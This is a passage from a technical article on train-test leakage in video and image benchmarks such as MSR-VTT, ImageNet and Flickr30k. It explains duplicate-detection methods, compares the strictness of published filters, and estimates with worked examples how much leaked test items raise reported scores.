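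These papers generally describe MSR-VTT by its number of clips and captions, without mentioning that some clips share a source video, though a paper may address this elsewhere. An earlier review of the field by Zhu and colleagues describes all three splits and also omits the overlap, which Dzabraev and colleagues had reported two years before.

The same review's table of 1k-A results includes ClipBERT and MMT but doesn't mark the difference in their training sets. Luo and colleagues list ClipBERT among models trained on 7,000 clips and MMT among those trained on 9,000. ClipBERT has an R@1 of 22.0% and MMT 24.6%, a gap of 2.6 points, which is about what one version of CLIP4Clip gained from the larger training set alone. Yang and colleagues handled this better by reporting results for the two training sets separately.

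If every model in a comparison trained on the same 9,000 clips, the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores, because every model's training data had the same overlap with the test videos. The ranking could still be wrong, since some models may benefit from that overlap more than others.

The 9,000-clip version also leaves no clips for validation, because its training and test sets use all 10,000. *EagleNet* uses the same 1,000 clips for validation and testing, which can raise the final score a little even when no video has clips in both the training and test sets. The official split has a separate validation set, which *SAVE* (2026) used to choose between versions of its model.

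*SAVE* and *When Fusion Order Matters* (2026) both report results on the official split as well as the 9,000-clip one. This helps, but the official test has a different candidate pool, so its scores can't be compared with the many published results on 1k-A. Training on the official 6,513 clips and testing on the 1k-A clips avoids shared identifiers and keeps the pool at 1,000. A team that wants more training data could take the 9,000 clips and delete the 415 siblings, leaving 8,585.

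## How can a shared clip be found among millions of videos?

Deleting MSR-VTT's 415 sibling clips requires only a list of YouTube identifiers. Finding a re-upload is harder because it has a new identifier, so developers have to recognise the footage itself. MSR-VTT's 2,990 test clips and HowTo100M's 1.22 million videos make about 3.6 billion pairs, far too many for people to watch. Developers therefore run quick checks on everything and reserve slower ones, above all human review, for pairs that look suspicious.

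### Names, identifiers and files

The easiest check is to compare dataset names, without examining any video. El Assadi and colleagues looked for the names of their benchmark's tasks among the training datasets that each model's developers had declared. They found at least one match for 15 of the 33 models and none for 11. The developers of the other seven had not given enough detail. This check can find models trained on a benchmark's own data, but not footage that two datasets share under different names. A model trained on HowTo100M would pass it for MSR-VTT, even though 147 of the MSR-VTT test clips come from videos in HowTo100M.

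Comparing identifiers finds those 147 clips and takes very little compute. It catches every clip from the same upload, even if someone has cropped or compressed it. It also flags pairs that share an upload but no footage, such as the first and last minutes of a talent show. *VidaForge* (2026), a set of open tools for preparing video training data, records each clip's source video and the seconds it covers, so users can check whether two clips from the same upload overlap.

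Comparing identifiers misses re-uploads, and some datasets have no identifiers. Dzabraev and colleagues had no YouTube identifiers for LSMDC's film scenes, a collection of animated GIFs or a set of short Twitter videos.

A file hash can find copies without identifiers. An algorithm such as SHA-256 computes a short string from a file's contents, and identical files always give the same string. But *Dataset Collections* (2026), a paper on medical images, points out that even a small change to a file's metadata or compression can produce a different string. The method therefore finds only unaltered copies. YouTube re-encodes uploads, so a file hash won't catch a clip re-uploaded there.

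File hashes are more useful when two datasets contain files from the same older collection. *Redirecting Teacher Supervision* (2026) used them to compare a training set with MVBench, a multiple-choice video benchmark. Both contain videos from Charades, a collection of everyday activities filmed at home, and the hashes revealed five identical files. The paper notes that the remaining videos may also overlap.

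### Comparing the pictures

To find altered copies, a program has to compare how the frames look. A perceptual hash is a short string designed so that similar pictures get similar strings. A common version shrinks the frame to a small grey picture, measures 64 broad patterns of light and dark, and records one bit for each pattern to show whether it is stronger than the median. The distance between two frames is the number of bits that differ.

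These hashes tolerate the changes that ordinary copying makes. *Robust Homomorphic Video Hashing* (2020) tested a hash for whole videos by making 5,500 altered versions of each of 11,278 videos, which gave over 62 million comparisons. The hash held up under various levels of compression and scaling and under moderate noise, but performed slightly worse when the picture was darkened.

Cropping or mirroring a frame moves its light and dark areas, which can change many bits of its hash. Small distortions can also change the hash. In an audit of scanned documents, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) explains that two scans of the same page often get different hashes because of scanner noise and slight warping. Filming a television screen with a phone would cause the same problem.

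Such changes affect embeddings less, because frames with the same content get similar vectors even if one has been cropped. Some networks are trained specifically to give altered copies of a picture similar vectors. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) used one of these, called SSCD, to compare two Vietnamese collections of captioned images. At a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.8, SSCD flagged 401 of the 558 test images in one collection as copies of training images in the other.

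Embeddings take more computing than hashes, and they also give similar vectors to different pictures of the same kind of thing. To allow for this, *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) took 5,000 images from a collection of 1.85 million, found each one's nearest neighbour in the rest, and set its cut-off so that only 1% of those neighbours counted as matches. Even so, its check could flag images of two different patients taken from the same view. A video check could similarly match clips from two cooks who film their frying pans from above.

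A person can usually tell such pairs apart at a glance, so human review remains the most reliable check. It also takes the most work, and it only works if a less laborious method has already put the real copies near the top of the list.

### How Dzabraev and colleagues searched

Dzabraev and colleagues first matched identifiers, then used embeddings to choose pairs for people to review. They took one frame per second from every video and turned each into a vector. For every pair of a test video and a training video, they calculated a matrix of cosine similarities between each frame of one and each frame of the other.

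In this invented example, five seconds of test video and six seconds of training video share four seconds of footage, shown in bold.

| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Training 3 | Training 4 | Training 5 | Training 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Test 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 | **0.97** | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Test 3 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.62 | **0.95** | 0.63 | 0.50 |
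| Test 4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.66 | **0.96** | 0.66 |
| Test 5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.65 | **0.96** |

If second 2 of the test video shows the same thing as second 3 of the training video, then the following seconds should match too. Shared footage therefore appears as a diagonal line of high values. The team averaged every diagonal run of four seconds and kept the highest average as the score for the pair:

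$$S = \max_{a,b}\ \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3} \cos\left(q_{a+k},\, g_{b+k}\right),$$

where $q_a$ is the vector for second $a$ of the test video and $g_b$ the vector for second $b$ of the training video.

There are six possible runs in the example:

| Run starts at | Training 1 | Training 2 | Training 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Test 2 | 0.48 | 0.61 | **0.96** |

The score is 0.96, and the run that produces it also shows where the shared footage begins. The highest single value in the matrix, 0.98, comes from two unrelated frames that look alike, perhaps close-ups of a cutting board. The run that starts there averages only 0.69 because the next three seconds don't match.

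The method tries every starting point, so it can find a copy with the introduction cut off. It would do worse on a copy that shares only a second or two of footage. It would also do worse on one played at a different speed, because the matching frames would drift away from the diagonal.

Finally, the team sorted the pairs by score and had people review the highest-scoring ones. Reviewers scrolled down a web page of video pairs and pressed a button whenever they saw a duplicate. The page recorded any pair they scrolled past without pressing it as a non-duplicate. This was quick enough for the team to assess more than 100,000 pairs, but an inattentive reviewer could mislabel a duplicate by scrolling past it.

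### Black frames and title screens

Many videos fade to black between scenes, and two black frames have a cosine similarity close to 1. Without a correction, pairs of videos that match only on their black frames would fill the top of the list.

The team dealt with this by giving less weight to frames dominated by one colour. If the most common colour fills more than 70% of a frame, the frame's weight is the share of its area that has some other colour. Otherwise its weight is 1. The program multiplies the cosine similarity of two frames by both weights, so two frames that are 95% black score at most

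$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0025.$$

The rule can also cause the search to miss real copies. A recorded slide show might have a plain white background over 75% of the screen. Each frame then has a weight of 0.25, and even two identical frames score only 0.0625. The search could easily miss copies of instructional videos with slides or screen recordings for this reason.

Title screens cause similar false matches when one channel opens all its videos with the same logo. Dzabraev and colleagues collected several hundred title screens, mostly by looking at false matches within ActivityNet, a benchmark of longer YouTube videos with a description for each event. If a frame's similarity to one of these screens was above 0.9, they replaced the frame's vector with zeros. A four-second run that contains one such frame can score at most 0.75, which keeps it away from the top of the list.

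### Estimating how many copies remain

Reviewers stop long before the end of the list, so they need to estimate what they have missed. Dzabraev and colleagues did this by making altered copies of test videos. They cropped each side of the frame to between 70% and 100% of its length, moved the start by up to a second, and scored each copy against its original. They also scored the test videos against the training videos, and treated these pairs as unrelated.

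Suppose that half of the artificial copies score higher than the 5,000th unrelated pair. Someone who has looked through 5,000 unrelated pairs has then probably found about half of the real copies too. If they found $M$ copies, and $p$ is the share of artificial copies they would have reached by that point, the estimated total is

$$\frac{M}{p}.$$

The team also used the same test to choose a network. Of the six they compared, the one trained on a billion Instagram images was best at ranking artificial copies above unrelated pairs.

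The estimates for four searches were:

| Training videos from | Test videos from | Pairs viewed | Test videos with a copy found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | MSR-VTT | 10,000 | 114 | 114 | 100% |
| ActivityNet | ActivityNet | 15,000 | 127 | 142 | 89% |
| Kinetics-700 | ActivityNet | 30,000 | 227 | 539 | 42% |
| HowTo100M | MSR-VTT | 5,000 | 15 | 320 | 5% |

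Kinetics-700 is a large collection of short YouTube clips that show 700 kinds of human action. An estimated 10% or so of ActivityNet's test videos overlap with Kinetics-700, and about the same share of MSR-VTT's overlap with HowTo100M. These estimates cover the embedding search alone, but they include copies that identifiers would also reveal. Adding the 147 identifier matches between HowTo100M and MSR-VTT to the estimated 320 would therefore count some copies twice.

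The identifiers offer a way to check the Kinetics estimate. By identifier alone, the team found 408 ActivityNet test videos that were also in Kinetics-700. The two methods together found 456. At least

$$408 + 227 - 456 = 179$$

videos must therefore have turned up in both searches, which means that the embedding search found at least 44% of the identifier matches. This is very close to the 42% that the artificial copies predicted. The check isn't perfect, since two clips with the same identifier may show different seconds, but it suggests that the estimate is about right. It also shows the value of comparing footage, which added 48 test videos that identifiers had missed.

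The HowTo100M estimate is much less certain. A count of 15 has a random error of about 4, which alone makes the total of 320 uncertain by about 80 either way. The estimate may also be too low, because the artificial copies differed from the originals only in their cropping and starting point, whereas real re-uploads may also have a logo or different colours. If this makes real copies harder to find, the reviewers found less than 5% of them.

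The team calculated that a full search of HowTo100M would mean viewing about 106,000 pairs, which they decided was too much work. They assumed that copies would keep turning up at the same rate, but copies should become rarer further down the list, so the real number is probably higher.

### How strict are current filters?

More recent teams have published filters that delete matches automatically. Three of them set very different limits on how far two hashes may differ.

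The most permissive filter comes from Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), who built *VideoKR*, a training set of questions about 145,000 educational and professional videos. They first removed 131 videos whose YouTube identifiers appeared in a benchmark. Then they took one frame per second, gave each frame a 64-bit perceptual hash, and divided the training videos into overlapping 20-second windows. For each benchmark video, they used an index to find the ten training windows most likely to match. They counted a match if at least 70% of the frames in the best window had hashes that differed from the benchmark's by 30 bits or fewer. This step removed another 877 videos.

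*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026), a system that answers questions about images and video by zooming in and tracking objects, allows the hashes of matching frames to differ by only 8 bits. It also accepts a frame as a match if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.93, which may catch copies that the hash misses. For a video to match, at least 70% of its frames must match by either method.

The strictest limit is in the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025), by a team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The team describes its filter for images, and the benchmarks it lists are image benchmarks. For each image's 64-bit hash, it notes which bits are 1. It uses a technique called MinHash to group images with similar lists, so that it doesn't have to compare every pair. Within a group, two images match if their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of positions on both lists divided by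 the number on either, is above 0.95. A typical hash has about 32 ones. If one of them changes to a zero, the similarity is

$$\frac{31}{32} \approx 0.97,$$

which still counts as a match. If two change, it is $30/32 \approx 0.94$, which doesn't. The filter therefore tolerates about one different bit. The report mentions partial crops among the changes it is meant to identify, but few crops would alter so little.

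Some simple probability shows how far apart these limits are. Two unrelated frames should agree on any given bit about half the time, so their hashes differ by 32 bits on average. A limit of 30 is barely below that. If the bits behave like independent coin tosses, the probability that two unrelated frames pass is

$$\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{k=0}^{30}\binom{64}{k} \approx 0.35.$$

The same calculation for the other limits gives:

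| Filter | Largest difference allowed | Chance that two unrelated frames pass |
|---|---|---|
| VideoKR | 30 bits | 35% |
| Pixelis (assuming 64-bit hashes) | 8 bits | 1 in 3.6 billion |
| Keye-VL | about 1 bit | 1 in 280 quadrillion |

Real frames aren't random, so two dark scenes or two talking heads will have similar hashes more often than this. That makes the chances given for the stricter filters too low, but the gap between the filters is still very large.

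VideoKR has to rely almost entirely on its 70% rule to tell copies from unrelated videos. The rule requires at least 14 of the 20 frames in a window to pass. If each frame in an unrelated window had an independent 35% chance of passing, the window would pass about once in 580 comparisons. The training videos average 344 seconds and yield about 47 million windows, so at that rate about 80,000 windows would match any given 20 seconds of benchmark video by chance.

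Neighbouring frames also look alike, which makes chance matches more common still. Suppose that both windows consist of four shots of five seconds, with no movement within a shot and all the cuts at the same moments. The frames now pass or fail in groups of five, and three of the four groups must pass. The chance of this is

$$4 \times 0.35^3 \times 0.65 + 0.35^4 \approx 0.13,$$

or about one in eight. If each window is a single unchanging shot, such as a lecturer beside a slide, the chance rises to the full 35%.

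The index passes only ten windows per benchmark video to the filter, which keeps the filter from removing tens of thousands of videos. But the index picks the windows that most resemble the benchmark video, so they are also the most likely to meet the filter's criteria by chance. Fu and colleagues do not report how many of the 877 videos were real copies, so that number is not a reliable measure of how much footage VideoKR shared with the benchmarks.

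Keeping only ten windows could also cause misses. The windows start one second apart, so a single training video with a long static shot can supply all ten. If someone had uploaded the same footage twice, the second copy might never be compared.

In Pixelis, Zhou pairs frames by their timestamps and, unlike Dzabraev and colleagues, doesn't describe trying other starting points. A copy that starts ten seconds late might therefore go unnoticed, even if every frame is identical.

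### The cost of false matches and misses

A false match usually does little harm when a developer is cleaning training data. Even if all 877 of VideoKR's matches were wrong, Fu and colleagues would have lost only 0.6% of their videos. It does more harm when one match leads to the removal of a whole source video. Dzabraev and colleagues found six MSR-VTT test clips with a copy in LSMDC. To be safe, they removed all 2,744 training clips that came from the same films.

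False matches are more harmful when the developer removes clips from the test set. *ViCLIP-OT* dropped 401 flagged images from its 558-image test set, leaving 157. For a score near 50%, that raises the sampling error from about 2 percentage points to 4. To make up for the loss, the developers also tested on the training images from the same collection, after removing matches from those too. False matches can also skew the remaining test set, because they are most common among videos that look alike, such as lectures.

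A missed copy is harder to notice. It stays in the training data, the developer reports that the data are clean, and any advantage the copy gives the model becomes part of the score.

The right limit therefore depends on the purpose. For cleaning a large training set, a permissive limit makes sense, even if it causes some needless deletions. A team reporting how much two datasets overlap needs to know that its matches are real. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* used a permissive first stage to find candidates and a strict second stage to confirm them. The second stage was tuned against hand-judged pairs so that every reported pair would be a real duplicate. This missed about one pair in six, so the paper presented its duplication rates as minimum figures.

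Checking a random sample of the remaining pairs is a poor way to measure how many copies the filter missed. Pixelis has 28,000 training videos and 2,000 test videos, which make 56 million pairs. If the filter had missed ten copies, a check of 10,000 random pairs would have about a 1 in 560 chance of finding one.

A much more informative check is to hide altered copies of test clips in the training data and count how many the filter finds. The copies should have logos, borders, changed colours and missing introductions as well as cropped edges, because real re-uploads do. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Zhou describes testing a filter this way, although it would take little extra work and would show which kinds of copy the filter misses.

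## How much does leakage raise a score?

In most image benchmarks that researchers have checked, models score less than one percentage point higher on the full test than on the clean items alone. Models often do far better on leaked items, but these tend to be a small share of the test.

Suppose that a share $p$ of the test has leaked, and that a model's accuracy is $A_L$ on the leaked items and $A_C$ on the clean ones. The reported score is

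$$S = p\,A_L + (1-p)\,A_C,$$

which exceeds the clean score by

$$S - A_C = p\,(A_L - A_C).$$

### A 14-point gap that adds 0.64 points

Ramos and colleagues measured both quantities for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images with text. They tested it on ImageNet, a benchmark of photos sorted into categories. OpenCLIP labels a photo by choosing the category name whose vector is closest to the photo's.

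Of the 50,000 test photos, 2,281 had an identical or nearly identical copy in LAION. OpenCLIP labelled 67.65% of these correctly and 53.54% of the others, so the full score was

$$\frac{2{,}281}{50{,}000} \times 67.65 + \frac{47{,}719}{50{,}000} \times 53.54 = 54.18\%.$$

The gap between leaked and clean photos is 14.11 points, but only 4.6% of the photos are leaked, so the leak adds 0.64 points to the full score. For the 271 photos with an identical copy, the gap is 6 points and the effect on the full score is 0.03 points. The paper also gives 2,281 as the number of clean photos, but this must be a misprint, since subtracting 2,281 from the 50,000 photos leaves 47,719, which reproduces the reported 54.18%.

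*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found 229 ImageNet training images among the 10,000 small images in the CIFAR-100 test set. The best model scored 95.63% on those images and 87.5% on the rest. Its score on the full test set was 87.7%, so including the leaked images raised it by 0.2 points.

These effects are small only because a small share of the test items leaked. In the Vietnamese test set that *ViCLIP-OT* checked, 72% of the images had a near-duplicate in the training data. A 14-point gap between leaked and clean images would have raised the overall score on that set by about 10 points.

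### Retrieval on Flickr30k

Ramos and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP on Flickr30k, a set of 31,783 captioned photos. The model had to find each photo's caption among all 31,783. The team drew 200 photos at random from each group, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. The pool of captions never changed, so its size can't have caused the differences between groups.

| Photos used as queries | R@1 | R@10 |
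|---|---|---|
| With an identical copy in LAION | 45.55 | 79.20 |
| Without an identical copy | 36.00 | 66.15 |
| With a nearly identical copy | 34.90 | 68.25 |
| Without a nearly identical copy | 33.05 | 63.75 |
| All 31,783 | 33.22 | 64.13 |

The R@1 of 36.00 for photos without identical copies is probably too high. The whole set scores 33.22 and the photos with copies score 45.55, so the rest must average slightly below 33.22. Ramos and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the small number of queries, but using fewer queries makes R@1 noisier without raising it on average. The ten draws may have happened to include easier photos. The real gap is therefore likely to be about 12 points, not 9.55. But only 1.81% of Flickr30k leaked into LAION, so the effect on the full score is at most about 0.2 points.

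R@1 varied much less between draws for the photos with identical copies (by 1.19 points, compared with 3.14 for those without). At most 575 photos leaked, so ten draws of 200 must have picked many of the same ones repeatedly. This overlap is a simpler explanation for the small spread than the one Ramos and colleagues suggest, which is that the model gives more stable results on photos it has already trained on. Because the draws overlapped, the small spread makes the 45.55 look more precise than it is.

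A more recent check found that leakage had almost no effect on retrieval scores. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) used a copy-detection network to compare three training collections with 25,417 test images. The network flagged 1,195 candidate pairs, and manual inspection confirmed 15 leaked test images. Removing them changed the average R@1 of three models by at most 0.02 points.

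### When leakage lowers a score

In the examples so far, the leaked images came with web text instead of the benchmark's own labels. Ramos and colleagues also tested two ResNets, image classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled training photos. Some ImageNet test photos appear in the training set, so this is full leakage within one dataset.

ResNet-50 scored 80.37% on the whole test set, but only 30.16% on the 789 test photos with an identical copy in the training set. The score on those photos was lower because 778 of them have a different label in the training set than in the test set.

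| Test photos with a copy in training | Number | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, same label | 11 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Identical, different label | 778 | 29.18% | 30.72% |
| Identical or nearly identical, same label | 812 | 96.06% | 95.44% |
| Identical or nearly identical, different label | 868 | 30.99% | 32.26% |

Suppose a photo of a desk with a computer on it is labeled "desk" in the training set and "monitor" in the test set. A model that has learned the training label will answer "desk", which counts as wrong on the test.

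For all 1,680 photos with an identical or nearly identical copy, ResNet-50 scored 62.44%, compared with 81.00% on the clean photos. Leakage is therefore associated with a full score that is 0.63 points lower, almost the same distance as OpenCLIP's but in the opposite direction. (The paper lists 36,720 clean photos here, which is probably another misprint. The right number is 48,320, and it reproduces the full score.)

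Memorization may not explain all of this loss, since a photo that fits two categories is hard to label in any case. A model that had never trained on the desk photo might choose "monitor" about half the time, and 30% is well below that. But if the test label is plainly wrong, even a model without leakage would nearly always miss it. Retraining the ResNets without these photos would show how much of the loss comes from the conflicting labels.

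Label conflicts are much rarer among the near-copies. Removing the identical photos from the larger group leaves 891, and only 90 of those have a different label. This may be because ImageNet's builders removed identical photos within each category but missed those that appeared in two categories.

### Are leaked images easier anyway?

Leaked images may simply be easier than the rest. A photo with many copies on the web is likely to show something common, such as a famous landmark from its usual angle, and the model may have trained on thousands of other photos of it.

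Let $A_L^{*}$ be the accuracy that the same model would have on the leaked items if it had never trained on them. Then

$$A_L - A_C = (A_L - A_L^{*}) + (A_L^{*} - A_C).$$

The first bracket is the effect of leakage. The second is the difference in difficulty, which would exist even without any leakage.

Ramos and colleagues compared the 2,281 leaked photos with 2,281 chosen at random, on which OpenCLIP scored 54.84%. The two groups are the same size, so size can't explain a difference in their scores. But a random sample is about as hard as the whole test, and the leaked photos may be easier, which could also raise their score.

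Their own figures give some reason to doubt that memory explains the whole gap. If it did, identical copies should help at least as much as near-copies. Yet OpenCLIP scored 60.15% on the 271 photos with identical copies, and removing these from the larger group leaves about 2,010 near-copies, on which it scored nearly 69%. Sampling error on the 271 photos is about 3 points, so the difference may be partly chance.

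Researchers can remove the difference in difficulty between leaked and new items by deciding in advance which items leak. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this with 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue to which is right. For each model and programming language, Singh trained one version on the answers to half of the tasks and another version on the answers to the other half. Every task was leaked for one version and new to the other, so an easy task could not favour either the leaked or the new results.

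Without the leaked answers, the models scored about 25%, which is what guessing gives. Leakage raised their accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 points. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gain was almost unchanged, at 3.21 to 10.31 points, so the models were not just recognising the exact wording.

This is good evidence that leakage can cause a gain, but the size of the gain doesn't carry over to image or video tests. Singh's models could only guess without the leaked answer, while a video-text model can often answer correctly by recognising what is on screen. Singh's training also repeated each answer many times, in two formats.

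### Retraining on LAION without the closest images

Researchers can measure the effect of leakage by removing the leaked images from the training data, training a new model and comparing it with the original. This works for benchmarks that have been on the web for years, where nobody can decide in advance what leaks. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did this for CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023).

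They first removed duplicate images from LAION, which left about 200 million. For each test image, they then found the most similar photo in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that photo was. This removes copies, but also many pictures that only resemble a test image. They repeated the process for several test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions.

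| Test | Test images with a near-copy in LAION | LAION images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70 of 50,000 | 377,340 | 62.12% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 of 50,889 | 8,342,783 | 48.61% | 43.22% |
| ImageNet-R | 297 of 30,000 | 5,735,749 | 72.63% | 68.28% |

Accuracy on ImageNet did not change. When the team repeated the experiment with ImageNet's training photos added to LAION, accuracy fell only from 68.66% to 68.62%.

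If the whole 14-point gap for OpenCLIP came from leakage, removing the copies should have lowered the score by about 0.64 points. A drop that large probably didn't occur, though a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. When the team removed images that resembled those in three other test sets, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points, which suggests that retraining alone can shift the score by that much. Removing repeats within LAION may also have reduced any memorization of the test photos, because the model trained on fewer copies of each.

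The two teams also found different numbers of leaked photos. Both used a cut-off of about 0.95, but with different versions of CLIP, and one found 2,281 ImageNet photos with a near-copy in LAION while the other found 70. If only 70 leaked, a 14-point gap would add just 0.02 points to the score. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* reports a similar discrepancy, with one network flagging 19.8% of a benchmark's images and another 4.2%. A manual check found that the flagged images showed different patients. Many of the 2,281 may likewise be photos of the same object in a different position, which would help explain why removing LAION's closest matches made no difference.

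The drop of 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch is real, but most of it can't come from losing copies. Only 3.1% of the sketches had a near-copy, and the original model labelled at most 69% of such sketches correctly. Even if the new model got all of them wrong, the loss would be only

$$0.031 \times 69 \approx 2.1 \text{ points}.$$

The remaining 3 or more points must have another cause, most likely the loss of millions of other drawings. Learning from other sketches of dogs is a legitimate way to get better at recognising sketched dogs. For ImageNet-R, the same calculation leaves more than 3 of the 4.4 points unexplained by copies.

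### Retraining on question-and-answer data

Cleaning had a larger effect on models that answer questions about images. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) combined more than 200 public sources into a training set of 24 million samples. They compared its images with those in 66 benchmarks, using the copy-detection network SSCD and a similarity cut-off of 0.95. They did the same for three older open collections, removed the matches from all four, and trained a small model on each collection before and after cleaning.

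| Training collection | Training images matching a benchmark | Loss after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 3.05% | 2.8 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.15% | 2.7 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 2.29% | 3.7 points |
| FineVision | 1.02% | 1.6 points |

The losses are averages over 11 benchmarks. The percentages in the middle column are shares of the training images, so they can't be used as $p$ in the formula. FineVision has 17.3 million images, so 1.02% is about 176,000 images, which could match a large part of many benchmarks.

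These collections contain questions and answers about the images, so some of the leakage may have been full, which is one reason to expect a larger effect than with LAION's web text. But part of the loss probably comes from removing legitimate data. Wiedmann and colleagues show that their filter can match two charts with the same template and different numbers. A model should be allowed to learn from one chart how to read another. They did not compare their filtering with removing the same number of random images.

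Wiedmann and colleagues released the collection without removing the matches, because a match is not definite proof of contamination. Their main comparison still holds when the matches are removed, because the model trained on FineVision had the highest score beforehand and lost the least.

DatologyAI's *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower test. It counts a training example as leaked only if its image matches a benchmark image and its text contains most of the accompanying question and answer. A matching image with a different question stays in the training data, because it doesn't give the model the answer. Matching text alone doesn't count, since "What is the title of this chart?" could refer to thousands of charts. For benchmarks without usable text, the filter compares only the images and requires a similarity of at least 0.995.

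This rule removed 0.19% of the training examples after they were compared with 62 benchmarks. It discards much less legitimate data than FineVision's rule, but by design it keeps most image-only leakage. The company applied it to every model in its comparison, so the results don't show how much the removed examples would have raised the scores.

### Why the original CLIP paper found so little

OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, contains an influential early study of overlap. The team trained the model without first removing test images, then searched the training data for overlaps with 35 datasets and compared the score on each full test set with the score on only the images that had no detected overlap.

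It found no overlap in nine datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the full score was rarely more than 0.1 points above the clean one. The largest difference was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a test of bird species with a 12.1% overlap. By the formula, this implies a gap of about

$$\frac{0.6}{0.121} \approx 5 \text{ points}$$

between leaked and clean birds.

Country211, which tests whether a model can identify where a photo was taken, had the largest overlap, at 21.5%. Including the leaked photos raised the overall score by only 0.2 points, which implies that the model scored less than one point higher on leaked photos than on clean ones. The team found that the text paired with the leaked photos often didn't mention the location. Training on a test image may help very little if the accompanying text doesn't contain the answer.

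These findings are compatible with those of Ramos and colleagues, who found a 0.64-point difference for OpenCLIP, close to the largest in the CLIP study. They emphasised the 14-point gap on leaked photos, while the CLIP team emphasised the overall difference. Both figures are useful because readers can use the overall difference to judge how far the published score may be off, and the gap to judge what would happen if more of the test leaked.

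Like any comparison of leaked and clean items, the CLIP team's method exaggerates the effect of leakage if the leaked images are easier than the clean ones, and hides it if they are harder. The team acknowledged this weakness, and *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) later criticised the analysis for assuming that overlapping images come from the same distribution as the rest of the test.

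Estimates of how much leakage raises a score can be badly wrong if the overlaps are misidentified. On Kinetics-700, a collection of action clips, CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the clips that seemed to overlap with its training data. Many of those apparent overlaps were black frames from transitions between scenes, which contain no action to recognise.

The CLIP team also relied on an earlier retraining experiment. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) describes image classifiers trained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of about 300 million images. The developers removed fewer than 50,000 training images that matched test images, and found no drastic difference between models trained with and without them. Results also barely changed when they removed near-duplicates from the test sets instead. These findings agree with the later ImageNet result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

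### What carries over to video

The formula applies unchanged to video, because R@k and multiple-choice accuracy are also averages over test items. It can be used to estimate roughly how much leakage from HowTo100M might raise MSR-VTT scores. Dzabraev and colleagues estimated that 320 of the 2,990 official test clips (10.7%) had a copy in HowTo100M. If the gap were 12 points, as it probably was for identical photos in Flickr30k, the full R@1 would be about 1.3 points above the clean R@1.

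The actual gap could be quite different. Where HowTo100M's narration doesn't match the picture, leakage may make little difference, as with the photos in Country211. A leaked clip paired with unrelated narration could even lower the score, if training associates the footage with the wrong words.

In retrieval, leakage may also raise the score on clean queries, which the formula doesn't account for. A leaked clip is the right answer to one query but a wrong answer to all the others, so a model that has learned exactly what a leaked cooking video shows may be less likely to return it for a clean query about onions. $A_C$ would then be higher than the score a model without leakage would get.

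The retraining results are harder to apply to other settings. In the closest equivalent on video, Dzabraev and colleagues retrained MMT without the sibling clips. Those clips had careful human captions, so the result is weak evidence of how leakage affects a model that trained on a few copies among millions of narrated videos. The LAION experiments are closer in scale, but they tested image classification, not clip retrieval.

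A direct test would train one model on all of HowTo100M, a second without the copies of MSR-VTT test clips, and a third with those copies but without an equal number of other videos on similar subjects. Any difference would be easiest to detect on the leaked clips. With 320 of them, sampling error is about 3 points, so a 12-point effect would stand out. Averaged over all 2,990 test clips, the same effect would shrink to 1.3 points, with a sampling error of nearly one point.

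## How much footage do current video benchmarks share with training data?

Audits that developers published in October and November 2026 found no overlap for most of the test sets they checked. The largest overlap was a third of the test videos. The source of the training footage mattered far more than the amount. The model with the largest overlap was trained on only 789 source videos, but 100 of them were also in the benchmark.

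Three teams compared their own training data with their tests, question by question. *V-JEPA-LM* presents a family of video question-answering models trained on 175 public sources. *Redirecting Teacher Supervision* describes a way for a small model to learn from a larger one. In *NexSight*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the model Sight-35B to search long videos for evidence.

| Audit | Test | What the team compared | Test questions on a shared video |
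|---|---|---|---|
| *V-JEPA-LM* | MVBench | File names and YouTube identifiers | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |
| *V-JEPA-LM* | TVBench | Same | 57 of 2,525 (2.3%) |
| *V-JEPA-LM* | TemporalBench | Same | 30 of 2,765 (1.1%) |
| *V-JEPA-LM* | Nine other test sets | Same | 0 of 26,198 |
| *Redirecting Teacher Supervision* | MVBench | File hashes | 5 of 4,000 (0.1%) |
| Xie and colleagues | Video-MME, long videos | Source identifiers | 300 of 900 (33%) |
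| Xie and colleagues | Part of LVBench | Source identifiers | 2 of 123 (1.6%) |

### Test clips that came from someone else's training set

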